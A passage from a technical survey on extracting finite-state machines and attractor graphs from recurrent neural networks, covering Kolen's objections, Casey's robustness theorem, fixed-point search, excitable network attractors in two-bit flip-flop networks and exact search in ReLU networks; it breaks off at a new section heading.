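Kolen also describes a recurrent network with three tanh units that behaves this way. It receives no input and outputs A if the first unit's activity is negative and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. They first fell on both sides of the output boundary at the seventh update, and after fifty updates they had spread over the whole attractor. He adds that it is very difficult to tell from observation whether such a system is non-deterministic with few states or deterministic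 with many.

The example shows that a small tanh network can be chaotic, and Tiňo and colleagues cite a demonstration that two recurrent units are enough. But Kolen's network had learned no task, so it is not evidence that training on a grammar leads to chaos. Chaos also need not prevent extraction if it never affects the output. Suppose the one-unit parity network, with the update h′ = tanh(3h(1 − 2x)), shares a hidden layer with chaotic units that affect neither h nor the output. Clustering the whole hidden vectors might then fail, but dividing them by the sign of h would still give the parity machine exactly.

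Wang and colleagues present their extractions from networks trained on the Tomita languages as an answer to Kolen, and conclude that extraction is "very insensitive" to the start vector. Their experiment does not test his argument directly, because they trained a separate network for each start vector and did not measure whether nearby vectors diverge within a single network. Their method also discards the rarer transitions, which removes the conflicts that Kolen's argument predicts.

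### The spinning wheel

Kolen's other argument, from his work with Jordan Pollack, concerns the standard ranking of languages by the memory they require. Regular languages require the least. A context-free language, such as balanced brackets, may require a stack, an unlimited store that a device can read only from the top. A context-sensitive language may require more than a stack.

Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left. If the observer looks ten times per turn, the record alternates between five r's and five l's. At other constant speeds the runs have other lengths, but each run of l's differs in length by at most one from the run of r's before it.

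Kolen and Pollack call one run of r's followed by one run of l's a sentence. They treat the sentences from wheels of many speeds as a language, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. Since the runs can be of any length, no finite-state machine can recognise this language, but a device with a stack can, so it is context-free. If the observer divides the same wheels into three sectors instead of two, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length, and the language is context-sensitive.

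They call this the observers' paradox, and conclude that computational complexity is not an intrinsic property of a physical system. The number of states is even easier to change, since a rock has one state if we look at it as a whole and an enormous number if we look at its atoms. They also cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proof that every open physical system can be interpreted as any finite-state machine. Kolen draws the same conclusion about recurrent networks, and attributes their apparent equivalence to finite-state machines to the researcher's bias.

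The wheel example is weaker than it seems, because a single wheel that turns once every ten observations needs only a cycle of ten states. The more complex languages appear only when the observer pools wheels of all speeds and cuts the records into sentences. Kolen and Pollack anticipate this objection and describe a single rotating point whose speed varies slowly, controlled by a chaotic process. Its run lengths again match with either two or three regions.

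A researcher who studies a trained network also has less freedom than the observer of the wheel. The task determines what counts as an input symbol, which unit carries the output, and which activities mean "accept". Together with the start vector, these determine which histories are equivalent, and therefore the minimal machine. In the parity network, started at 0.5, the sign of h gives the two-state parity machine. Recording whether the size of h exceeds 0.95 instead gives a three-state machine that indicates only whether at least two symbols have arrived. Both machines are correct, but only the parity machine describes the network's output. Kolen's warning applies to researchers who choose the output afterwards, or who call clusters "states" without checking them against the output.

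Kolen accepts that none of this matters to an engineer who wants a finite-state machine and will throw the network away. He is more critical of Zeng, Goodman and Smyth's step-function networks. In his view, these networks cluster in the same trivial sense as a digital circuit, and researchers already have efficient algorithms for learning finite-state machines without a network.

### What Casey proved

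Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed that under certain conditions a network must contain the minimal machine. Tiňo and colleagues describe his setting, which has three main assumptions:

1. The network recognises a regular language, so its answers agree with those of a finite-state machine on strings of every length.
2. Noise disturbs the hidden vector, but always by less than some fixed amount ε. The answer has to be correct for every sequence of hidden vectors that such noise could produce.
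3. The vectors that mean "accept" and the vectors that mean "reject" form two closed regions, which means that each region includes its own boundary.

Casey justifies the noise by pointing out that every digital computer makes rounding errors, and that only solutions that survive them are of interest.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on discrete-time recurrent neural networks, restates the theorem's first conclusion, that each state of the machine has its own closed region of hidden space. These regions are separate from one another and have non-empty interiors, so a state is never just a set of isolated points. The theorem's second conclusion is that if a symbol keeps the minimal machine in its current state, the network must have an attractor for that state when the symbol repeats.

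Noise has these consequences because, after any update, it can carry the hidden vector to any point within ε of where it would otherwise have been. All these points must lead to correct answers for every continuation, so they belong to the same state, and the state's region contains a ball of radius ε. Regions for different states cannot overlap, because some continuation requires different answers from them. The units' activities are bounded, so only a finite number of these balls fit. If a symbol leaves the machine in the same state, the update for that symbol must carry the state's region into itself with a margin of at least ε. Trajectories that repeatedly enter such a region converge to an attractor inside it.

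Casey also concluded more broadly that networks with noise in their hidden vectors can perform only finite-state computations. His original proof of this corollary was faulty. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) restated the theorem in a more general form and gave a new proof.

The one-unit parity network meets the conditions. Suppose noise can move h by up to 0.4 after every update. Let the Even region run from 0.5 to 1.4 and the Odd region from −1.4 to −0.5. From either region, an update gives h an absolute value between 0.905 and 1, and noise leaves that absolute value between 0.505 and 1.4. The symbol 0 therefore keeps h in its region, and the symbol 1 moves it to the other. The values between −0.5 and 0.5 belong to neither region, and h never takes them if it starts at 0.5.

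This network can tolerate noise of up to about 0.43, the largest value of tanh(3h) − h for positive h. If the noise is stronger, a series of disturbances can carry h across 0 from any starting point. If the update uses 0.9 instead of 3, tanh(0.9h) − h is negative for every positive h, so the network tolerates no noise and the theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem also supports the grid method. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, cite Casey for the result that the method recovers the machine from a robust network if the grid is fine enough. For the parity network started at 0.1, three intervals are too few, but any number above ten gives the right machine because no interval then contains reachable values of both signs. But in general, a researcher does not know in advance how fine the grid must be or whether the network is robust.

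Kolen's objection is compatible with Casey's theorem because Casey's conditions exclude the kind of divergence that changes the output, and Kolen's example violates those conditions. A robust network may still be chaotic inside a region, or split that region into redundant clusters.

### Loops and cycles in trained networks

Tiňo and colleagues studied the same correspondence without assuming noise. They covered the hidden space with a grid of several hundred points per side, ran the network from each point on a set of short strings that distinguish the machine's states, and grouped the points that gave identical outputs, regardless of the distance between them. In their small experiments, the resulting regions were connected and simple in shape.

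One of these networks had two recurrent units and had learned a machine with three states, A, B and C. The symbol a leaves A and C unchanged and moves B to C. The symbol b swaps A and B and leaves C unchanged. When the researchers repeated a, they found one stable fixed point in A's region and another in C's, and vectors from B's region moved into C's. When they repeated b, they found a stable fixed point in C's region and an attracting cycle of period two, with one point in A's region and one in B's. The parity network shows the same pattern under repeated 0s and 1s.

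Tiňo and colleagues proved less than they observed. If a network exactly matches a machine and a symbol loops at some state, then repeating the symbol keeps hidden vectors in that state's region. This does not guarantee a stable fixed point, so they also assume that the region's vectors come arbitrarily close to a corner of the hidden space, where every unit is at its minimum or maximum, and that the update keeps every unit on the corner's side of the midpoint. A stable fixed point then exists near the corner if all the weights are multiplied by a large enough factor. For example, in the parity network with 0.9 in its update, multiplying the weight by anything above 1.12 creates the two stable fixed points that the network lacks.

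### Networks that the theorem does not cover

Casey's theorem assumes that the network is right on strings of every length, which no finite test can confirm. Many trained networks only approximate their task. Tiňo and colleagues counted the stable fixed points that a two-unit network had under repeated a as it trained. This was the network whose four-state machine broke down on long runs of a. It had one stable fixed point at first and gained a second in epoch 59 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It had three from epoch 138 to epoch 321. Then one of them merged with a saddle and disappeared, which left two.

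They found a similar failure in a larger network with six recurrent units, trained on a machine with seven states, each with a loop on the symbol a. The network did well on short strings, but under repeated a it had stable fixed points for only three of the seven states. A fourth fixed point matched no state of the machine. The other four states stayed correct for only 5, 8, 27 and 40 repetitions.

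Blair and Pollack tested directly whether trained networks behave like finite-state machines. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the hidden vectors that the network can reach into "accept" and "reject".
2. Split each region according to the regions that its vectors enter on a 0 and on a 1.
3. Repeat the splitting until each symbol carries every region into a single region.

They prove that if the splitting ends, the resulting machine matches the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never ends. In practice they had to round the hidden vectors to a grid of points, which forces the splitting to end, so they ran it on two grids and compared the sizes of the largest machines. A size that stays the same suggests a regular language, while rapid growth suggests a non-regular one.

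They trained one network with two recurrent units on each of the seven Tomita languages, using Tomita's small original training sets. These were the results when each network had first learned its training data:

| Language | States in the minimal machine | Largest machine, 200 × 200 grid | Largest machine, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
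| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Five of the seven networks therefore appeared to have learned a non-regular language. After more training, both grids gave a four-state machine for language 4 and a three-state machine for language 6. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular even after 10,000 epochs.

The change can be sudden. After 371 epochs, the network for language 4 classified all its training strings correctly, but the finer grid gave a machine with 2,564 states. One epoch later, after the weights moved by a total distance of only 0.004, the same procedure gave the four-state minimal machine.

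Blair and Pollack call the comparison of grids strong evidence, not proof, and suggest that more comprehensive training sets might lead to regular languages more often. Their test still makes part of Kolen's objection measurable. A finer grid yields the same machine for some of the networks, while for others the number of states depends on the resolution, as Kolen and Pollack would expect.

The theorem also depends on the noise being bounded. Maass and Sontag's *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* shows that recurrent networks cannot recognise many regular languages when the noise is Gaussian, because Gaussian noise is occasionally very large. With parity, for example, if noise reverses the sign of h with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of earlier steps, the answer after n symbols is correct with probability (1 + 0.998^n)/2. This is 57% after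 a thousand symbols and approaches 50% as strings get longer.

Some networks do not even approximate a finite-state machine. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages by using the movements of the hidden vector before it settles. By Casey's corollary, such a network cannot do this for strings of every length if its hidden vector is noisy. But for the lengths it can handle, a description based on attractors would omit the part of the trajectory that the network uses to count.

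### Untrained networks as a control

Even if an extracted machine describes a network correctly, the machine may not be a result of training. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková reported in 2004 that untrained networks with small weights already cluster their hidden vectors by the most recent inputs.

A single unit shows how this happens. Let the update be h′ = tanh(0.2h + u), where u is 0.5 for the symbol 1 and −0.5 for the symbol 0, and let h start at 0. The small weight of 0.2 reduces the influence of each symbol at least fivefold with every further step, so the latest symbols dominate. After two or more symbols, h always lies in one of four narrow ranges:

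| Last two symbols | Range of h |
|---|---|
| 00 | −0.543 to −0.519 |
| 10 | −0.402 to −0.373 |
| 01 | 0.373 to 0.402 |
| 11 | 0.519 to 0.543 |

A clustering algorithm could easily find these four groups, and the transitions between them are deterministic. If the output is 1 whenever h exceeds 0.5, the network accepts exactly the strings that end in 11. Although the network has learned nothing, its minimal machine has three states and a fidelity of 1 on strings of every length.

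Clear clusters and high fidelity are therefore poor evidence of learning if the machine needs only the last few symbols. Parity is a better test because no fixed number of recent symbols determines the answer. The cluster trees of Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland are also better evidence. Their small networks grouped vectors by grammar node even when the latest letters differed, which a network dominated by its latest input would not do.

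A random network can also have a longer memory. In *Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network*, Hilty and Miller (2026) simulated a network of paired excitatory and inhibitory units. They set the weights within each pair so that it would have two stable states on its own, silent and active. The connections between pairs were weak and random. With N pairs, such a network can have up to 2^N attractors.

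Hilty and Miller gave a network of five pairs a task adapted from an experiment with mice. The task was to decide whether a series of six cues contained more left cues or more right cues. Each cue was a brief pulse of input, and random input weights distinguished left from right. To extract the machine, they started from the silent attractor, applied each kind of cue, let the network settle, and repeated this from every new attractor until no more appeared. They then labeled each final attractor "left" or "right" in the way that gave the most correct answers.

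With one pair of cues, the network solved the task perfectly using four states, the minimum according to Hilty and Miller. Relying on a single cue would have given a score of only 73%. But when they varied the strength and duration of the pulses, only a small subset of the settings came close to a perfect score.

The four-state machine correctly describes this network, and its states are real attractors, but training did not create them. Hilty and Miller designed the weights within the pairs. They also chose the best possible read-out after seeing the attractors, which is the kind of freedom Kolen warned about. To attribute an extracted machine to training, a study needs to repeat the extraction on untrained networks of the same design, with the same freedom to choose cues and read-outs, and show that the trained network has something the untrained ones lack.

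## Extracting an attractor graph from a network that stores two bits

Hilty and Miller built attractors into their network, but training can also produce them. Researchers often study how this happens with a memory task called the flip-flop, in which a network stores one or more bits, each with the value 1 or −1. Each bit has its own input, which is zero most of the time. A brief pulse of 1 or −1 sets the bit to that value, and the network has to keep the value until a pulse of the opposite sign arrives, while ignoring pulses for the other bits. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) includes a one-bit version because it requires stable fixed points on either side of a boundary.

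*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) used the two-bit version. At each time step, the input was (0, 0) with probability 0.9 and otherwise one of four equally likely pulses. The table gives the new bits after each pulse, with a dash where nothing should change.

| Stored bits | Pulse (1, 0) | Pulse (−1, 0) | Pulse (0, 1) | Pulse (0, −1) |
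|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | – | (−1, 1) | – | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | – | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | – |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | – | – | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | – | (−1, 1) | – |

The minimal machine for this task has four states, one for each pair of bits. It has 20 transitions, counting those for the input (0, 0), and eight of them change the state. In a diagram with the states at the corners of a square, these eight are arrows in both directions along each side. No arrow runs along a diagonal, because no single pulse changes both bits.

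In this task, the network receives an input of zero most of the time, so its autonomous dynamics describe what it does between pulses.

### Finding fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a widely used method for finding the fixed points of a trained network. Let F(h) be the hidden vector that follows h when the input is zero. The method uses the quantity

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²,

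which is half the squared length of the step that the network takes from h. It is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the hidden vector moves slowly. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time, so they use the velocity of the hidden vector in place of the step.) The search has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the trajectory.
2. Pick a random sample of hidden vectors from the trajectory.
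3. Starting from each of these vectors, change h so as to reduce q, until q stops falling.
4. Keep the results for which q is zero to within numerical precision. These are the fixed points.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes at each fixed point, which show how many directions attract and how many repel.

Running the network forward with zero input is simpler but finds only attractors, since trajectories move away from saddles. In the one-unit parity network, where F(h) = tanh(3h), running forward from h = 0.1 leads to the attractor at 0.995. Reducing q from the same starting point leads to the unstable fixed point at 0.

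However, the search can miss fixed points because its results depend on where it starts. Between 0 and 0.995, q peaks at about 0.38. If the search moves in small steps, it reaches 0 from any starting value below this peak and 0.995 from any value above it. The parity network, started at 0.5, never visits a value between −0.38 and 0.38. A search from its trajectory would therefore find both attractors but miss the unstable fixed point between them, unless the optimiser jumped across the peak.

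Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on the three-bit flip-flop. They searched from 600 hidden vectors, taken from trajectories that covered every switch of a single bit, and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single repelling direction, and the other two had four repelling directions and no obvious use. Some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them, which Sussillo and Barak contrast with networks designed to store patterns.

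They then tested whether the network uses the saddles when it switches. They chose the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and increased the size of the pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle, until the network settled on the new attractor instead of returning to the old one. This causal intervention supports the claim that the saddle marks the point of decision, though it covers only one of the 24 switches.

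The search also finds points where q has a minimum slightly above zero. The hidden vector drifts at these slow points, but may do so too slowly to matter during the task. Sussillo and Barak trained another network, with 100 units, to output the average of the last two pulses, which could have any size. It stored the two pulse sizes on a nearly flat sheet of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. A graph with two nodes would describe this network poorly because its memory is continuous.

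### From fixed points to a graph

Ceni and colleagues extended the search into an algorithm that returns an attractor graph:

1. Run the trained network on random pulses and record the trajectory.
2. Minimise q from random vectors on the trajectory. Sort the solutions by their number of repelling directions, and use k-means within each group to merge solutions that differ only by numerical error. The stable fixed points become the nodes of the graph.
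3. For each attractor, collect the jumps that pulses cause nearby. A jump is the difference between the hidden vectors just before and just after a pulse.
4. Apply principal component analysis to these jumps. This method ranks directions by how much the jumps vary along them, and the algorithm keeps the first few.
5. Lay a regular grid of points along these directions, centred on the attractor and wide enough to cover the places where the pulses land.
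6. Start the network at each grid point, run it with zero input, and record the attractor on which it settles.
7. Draw an edge from attractor i to attractor j if at least one grid point around i leads to j.

The edges are excitable connections, a concept from *Designing heteroclinic and excitable networks in phase space* (Ashwin and Postlethwaite, 2015). An excitable connection of amplitude δ leads from attractor i to attractor j if some point within distance δ of i lies in the basin of j. The smallest such δ is the excitability threshold. Ashwin and Postlethwaite point out that any set of attractors becomes fully connected if the amplitude is large enough. The edges of an attractor graph therefore depend on how large a disturbance the researcher considers, much as the number of states in Kolen's examples depends on the observer.

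Ceni and colleagues attach three numbers to each edge. They estimate the threshold as the distance from i to the nearest grid point that leads to j. The volume ratio compares the number of grid points that lead to j with the number that lead away from i:

volume ratio = (grid points around i that lead to j) / (grid points around i that do not lead back to i).

Effective excitability is the volume ratio divided by the threshold. It is high if the basin of j begins close to i, or if that basin fills much of the space around i outside i's own basin. Ceni and colleagues interpret a high value as a switch that is easy to trigger.

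The edges aren't labelled with input symbols, so the graph shows which switches are possible but not which pulse causes each one. Until someone adds the labels, the graph can't be used to predict an output sequence or be scored for fidelity. Hilty and Miller's procedure would provide the labels by trying every pulse at every attractor. With four attractors and four pulses, this takes 16 runs and yields the complete finite-state machine. The grid takes thousands of runs, but it shows how close each attractor is to an unwanted switch.

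### Networks with known attractors

Ceni and colleagues first tried the algorithm on two small networks whose weights they had chosen by hand. The smaller one has two neurons, and its output is the hidden vector itself. With pulses u₁ and u₂, the update is

h₁′ = tanh(3h₁ + 3bh₂ + 6u₁), h₂′ = tanh(3h₂ + 3bh₁ + 6u₂),

where b sets the strength of the coupling between the neurons.

If b = 0, the neurons are independent, and without pulses each one behaves like the parity unit with its input held at 0. The network then has four attractors, near (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the basin of each is the quadrant that contains it. If the hidden vector is near (1, 1) and the pulse (−1, 0) arrives, the first neuron moves to tanh(3 − 6), about −0.995, and the second to tanh(3), about 0.995. The first bit flips and the second stays the same, as the task requires. The pulse (1, 0) instead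 takes the first neuron to tanh(3 + 6), which is almost exactly 1, so the network stays near (1, 1).

The three numbers are also easy to work out for this network. Ceni and colleagues used a grid with sides of length 4 for their hand-designed networks. Around the attractor near (1, 1), such a grid just covers the places where pulses land, which are about 1.99 away. A very fine grid would give these results:

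| Attractor reached | Share of grid points | Threshold | Volume ratio | Effective excitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 56% | – | – | – |
| (−1, 1) | 19% | 0.995 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| (1, −1) | 19% | 0.995 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| (−1, −1) | 6% | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The two wanted switches have about 4.2 times the effective excitability of the unwanted one, which crosses the diagonal. This ratio depends on the size of the grid. If the sides had length 18, the other three basins would take up more similar shares of the grid, and the ratio would fall to 1.8. Effective excitability is therefore hard to compare between studies that use different grids.

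The graph also contains the diagonal edge, although no pulse ever causes that switch. The edge appears because the algorithm examines every grid point, including those that no pulse reaches. Ceni and colleagues' formal definition of the threshold considers only the points that the task's inputs can reach from the attractor. Under that definition, the wanted switches would have a threshold of 1.99, and the diagonal one would have no threshold and therefore no edge. Ceni and colleagues say that an unwanted edge in the graph does not mean that the network uses it.

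A positive b favours the attractors whose bits are equal. As b increases, the basins of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) shrink, and at b ≈ 0.47 these two attractors disappear. For a network with positive coupling, the algorithm found three thresholds: 0.49 for a switch from unequal to equal bits, 1.39 for a switch in the other direction, and 1.42 for the unwanted switch between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The last two are so close that distance alone barely distinguishes a wanted switch from an unwanted one. The network is still reliable because its pulses push the hidden vector parallel to an axis rather than along the diagonal.

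The larger network uses a separate pair of neurons for each bit. One parameter moves the saddles closer to the attractors or further away, which lowers or raises all the thresholds together. The network has 25 fixed points, of which four are attractors, 20 are saddles and one repels in every direction. Its thresholds were 0.83 for wanted switches and 1.19 for unwanted ones, which agrees well with the design. The pairs are independent, so changing both bits at once requires two displacements of 0.83 at right angles, a total distance of about 1.17.

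### Trained networks and spurious attractors

Next, Ceni and colleagues applied the algorithm to trained networks of 500 neurons. They used echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights are random and training sets only the weights from the neurons to the output. The output feeds back into the neurons, so training still changes how the hidden vector moves. The random weights were small enough that weak activity died away without input before training. Ceni and colleagues assume that the zero vector was the only attractor then, in which case training created the later ones.

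In one accurate network, the attractors lay almost exactly in a plane within the 500-dimensional hidden space, and the trajectory spent most of its time near that plane. But pulses pushed the hidden vector out of the plane, and the jumps around each attractor extended in three dimensions. Keeping only the few directions in which the whole trajectory varies most, a common simplification, would have preserved the attractors but discarded directions that the network needs for switching. The algorithm therefore looks for directions separately around each attractor. The unwanted edges in this network had much higher thresholds than the wanted ones.

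Another network had a low mean squared error, about 0.001, but its graph had six nodes instead of four. The two extra nodes were spurious attractors, stable fixed points that the task does not require, with outputs (0.84, 0.40) and (−0.84, −0.40). Around time step 13,200, the network should have output (−1, −1) but made a clearly visible error. Ceni and colleagues attribute the error to a switch into the spurious attractor with output (−0.84, −0.40). The graph has an edge with relatively high effective excitability from the proper attractor for (−1, −1) to this spurious attractor.

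An engineer can learn much more from this explanation than from the squared error. The evidence for it is that the faulty output matches the output at the spurious attractor, and that an edge leads to that attractor. A direct test would be to change the weights until the spurious attractor disappears, then check whether the error disappears too.

The spurious attractors had little effect on the stored bits. Ceni and colleagues found that the network still responded consistently after entering one, and that the strongest edges from it led to the proper attractors. The outputs at both spurious attractors also have the correct signs. If we read only the sign of each output, a spurious attractor and its proper neighbour represent the same state, and minimisation would reduce the six nodes to four. The minimal machine would be correct, but we could no longer use it to explain the error.

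Ceni and colleagues also report, without giving the data, that a network has many attractors if it is trained with too little regularisation, a penalty on large output weights. An engineer who found spurious attractors in a graph could therefore try a stronger penalty.

### Predicting which network tolerates noise

Ceni and colleagues suggest using the graph to choose between equally accurate networks. They selected two networks, each with a mean squared error of about 0.0001 in training. The first network's graph had two unwanted edges, and the wanted edges leaving some attractors had very unequal effective excitabilities. The second's had no unwanted edges, and the effective excitabilities of its wanted edges were balanced. They expected the second network to tolerate more noise.

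To test this, they ran both networks for 100,000 time steps on the same inputs and added random noise to the input of every neuron at every step. These were some of the mean squared errors:

| Standard deviation of the noise | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| 0.08 | 0.349 | 0.072 |
| 0.10 | 0.466 | 0.139 |
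| 0.14 | 0.686 | 0.348 |
| 0.16 | 0.740 | 0.461 |

Ceni and colleagues say that performance broke down at a noise level of 0.08 in the first network and 0.14 in the second, with nearly the same error at those two levels. The difference is large, and the networks' accuracy without noise did not predict it. But the comparison involves only two networks, so even if the graphs contained no information about noise tolerance, the network with the cleaner graph would have had an even chance of being the more robust one. A convincing test would rank many networks by their graphs before measuring their noise tolerance.

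The grid covers only the three directions that pulses use, whereas the noise pushes the hidden vector in all 500. The nearest way out of a basin may lie in a direction that the grid does not cover, so a threshold over all directions cannot be larger than one restricted to the pulse directions, and it may be much smaller.

### What the algorithm can miss

The grids for the 500-neuron networks had 12 points along each side, or 1,728 points in three dimensions. Each side had length 18, so if the points were evenly spaced, neighbours were about 1.6 apart. The nearest points to the attractor would then be 1.4 away, and the estimated thresholds could not be smaller than that. Small basins could also fall between the points. Ceni and colleagues acknowledge that the unwanted edges they did not find in their second network may exist but be too small for the grid to detect.

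The number of grid points grows quickly as the grid gets finer or gains dimensions. At 12 points per edge, a ten-dimensional grid would need 12¹⁰ points, about 6 × 10¹⁰, for each attractor. The two-bit task avoids this problem because it has only four kinds of pulse, but a task with many different inputs might push the hidden vector in many more directions.

The method can tolerate some gaps in the initial search for fixed points. If the search misses an attractor, some grid points will settle on a fixed point that isn't in the list, and a researcher can add it. Missing a saddle doesn't affect the edges, because the algorithm finds them by running the network, not by looking for boundaries. Attractors that are not fixed points are harder to handle. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes flip-flop networks that can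 hold a stored value as either a fixed point or an oscillation. Minimising q doesn't find an oscillation, because the hidden vector keeps moving. A network may also have a single fixed point but behave as though it had several states, in which case its graph would have one node and no edges.

The length and spacing of the pulses also matter. Ceni and colleagues used pulses that lasted a single step. During a longer pulse, the hidden vector would begin to move towards the attractors that the network has under that input, as Tiňo and colleagues saw when they repeated a symbol, and the outcome could depend on the pulse's length. Spacing matters because the algorithm counts only jumps that begin near an attractor. With a pulse probability of 0.1 per step, about 65% of pulses arrive within ten steps of the previous one. If a network took more than ten steps to settle, the graph would leave out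 most of the pulses.

Ceni and colleagues tested one type of network on one task that calls for a few stable memories, using brief input pulses separated by silence. An attractor graph suits these conditions particularly well. Ceni and colleagues say that their results describe all discrete-time recurrent networks with inputs, but the experiments are too narrow to support that claim. They list longer inputs and attractors other than fixed points as future work.

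### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

For some networks, linear algebra can replace the numerical search. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) consider networks of rectified linear units, which pass on their activity if it is positive and output zero otherwise. The signs of the activities divide the hidden space of a network with M units into 2^M regions, and the update is linear within each region. A linear update normally has exactly one fixed point, which we can compute by solving a set of equations. The solution is a real fixed point of the network if it lies inside the region. Otherwise, Eisenmann and colleagues call it virtual.

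For example, take two units that inhibit each other:

h₁′ = 1 − 2 max(h₂, 0), h₂′ = 1 − 2 max(h₁, 0).

There are four regions, and each gives one candidate:

| Signs of h₁ and h₂ | Solution | Real or virtual | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, − | (1, −1) | Real | Stable |
| −, + | (−1, 1) | Real | Stable |
| +, + | (1/3, 1/3) | Real | Repels in every direction |
| −, − | (1, 1) | Virtual | – |

The two stable fixed points could store one bit. But the network also has a third attractor that this search doesn't find, a cycle that alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). We can find such cycles by applying the same method to two or more updates in a row, choosing a region for each step.

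Checking every region is practical for two units but not for many. A network with 20 units has more than a million regions, and for cycles of length k there are about 2^(Mk) combinations. Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points), instead starts in a random region and solves the equations there. If the solution is virtual, it moves to the region that contains the solution and tries again. After reaching a real solution or a limit on the number of attempts, it restarts from another random region. In the example, a search that starts in the region where both activities are negative moves to the region where both are positive and finds (1/3, 1/3) there.

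In tests on networks with two units, the number of regions that SCYFI had to search grew only linearly with the length of the cycle. Eisenmann and colleagues also built larger networks around one known fixed point and measured how long the algorithm took to find it. The search time usually grew polynomially or more slowly with the number of units, whereas the time for an exhaustive search grows exponentially. They also analysed a network with 2²⁰ regions, trained on voltage recordings from a rodent neuron. SCYFI found a stable 39-step cycle in this network that corresponded to the neuron's spikes. The cycle was the network's main behaviour, and a search restricted to fixed points would have missed it.

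The solutions are exact, but the list of them may be incomplete. With enough restarts, the search will almost certainly find them all, but nobody knows in advance how many restarts it needs. Eisenmann and colleagues could prove stronger results about its speed only under special conditions on the weights.

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that traces the boundary between basins directly, which may offer an alternative to the grid. The algorithm starts at a saddle. The boundary is the set of points that the saddle attracts, and within the saddle's own region this set is flat and determined by the eigenvectors of the attracting directions. To extend the boundary, the algorithm samples points on this flat piece and runs the network backwards to see where they came from. It then fits a flat or curved surface to the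 points that land in each neighbouring region, and repeats from there.

The boundary found this way includes directions that pulses don't use. In principle, a researcher could therefore measure the distance from an attractor to the boundary in the whole hidden space, which is the distance that matters for noise. The method requires every hidden vector to have exactly one predecessor, so that the network can run backwards. Like SCYFI, it works only for piecewise-linear networks, so neither method applies directly to the tanh networks of Ceni and colleagues.

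### Building a network from a graph

Ashwin and Postlethwaite did the reverse, constructing a network from a given graph. Their 2015 construction works for any finite directed graph without edges from a node to itself, and uses one cell for each node and one for each edge. The two-bit flip-flop has four nodes and eight edges, so it would require 12 cells. Transitions that leave the bits unchanged need no edges, because the network stays at an attractor unless something disturbs it.

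In *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2020) needed only one cell per node. A cell influences other cells only when its activity is above a threshold of about 0.5. In their standard example, each cell has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.3 to the next cell along each outgoing edge, and −0.7 to the previous cell along each incoming edge. All other weights are zero.

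In a graph where A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A, the activities of A, B and C settle at 1, 0.3 and −0.7 when A is active. B is just below the threshold, and a push of slightly more than 0.2 activates it. B then lowers A's activity to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which switches A off. B settles at 1, C at 0.3 and A at −0.7, and the network can then move from B to C. Moving the weight of 0.3 closer to the threshold makes the network respond to smaller pushes.

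Ashwin and Postlethwaite prove that this construction works for graphs of any size, with three restrictions. No edge may lead from a node to itself, no two nodes may have edges in both directions, and no node may lead to two others that are connected by an edge. The proof uses a piecewise-linear version of the threshold, and simulations suggest that a smooth version also works. The second restriction rules out the flip-flop graph, in which every edge has a reverse edge. If A led to B and B led to A, the single weight from A to B would have to be both 0.3 and −0.7.

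These constructions prove that recurrent networks can contain attractor graphs of almost any shape, but not that training produces them. They also provide test cases for extraction, because the correct graph is known in advance. However, when several edges leave the same node, unintended attractors with two active cells may appear, and Ashwin and Postlethwaite had to adjust another weight to suppress them.

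## Testing an extracted machine with queries and counterexamples

An attractor graph shows which switches between attractors a network can make, but without input labels it can't predict the network's output for a given string. Extraction with queries starts from the network's outputs. The algorithm builds a complete candidate finite-state machine, searches for a string on which the machine and the network disagree, and uses that string to correct the machine.

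### Learning a machine from queries

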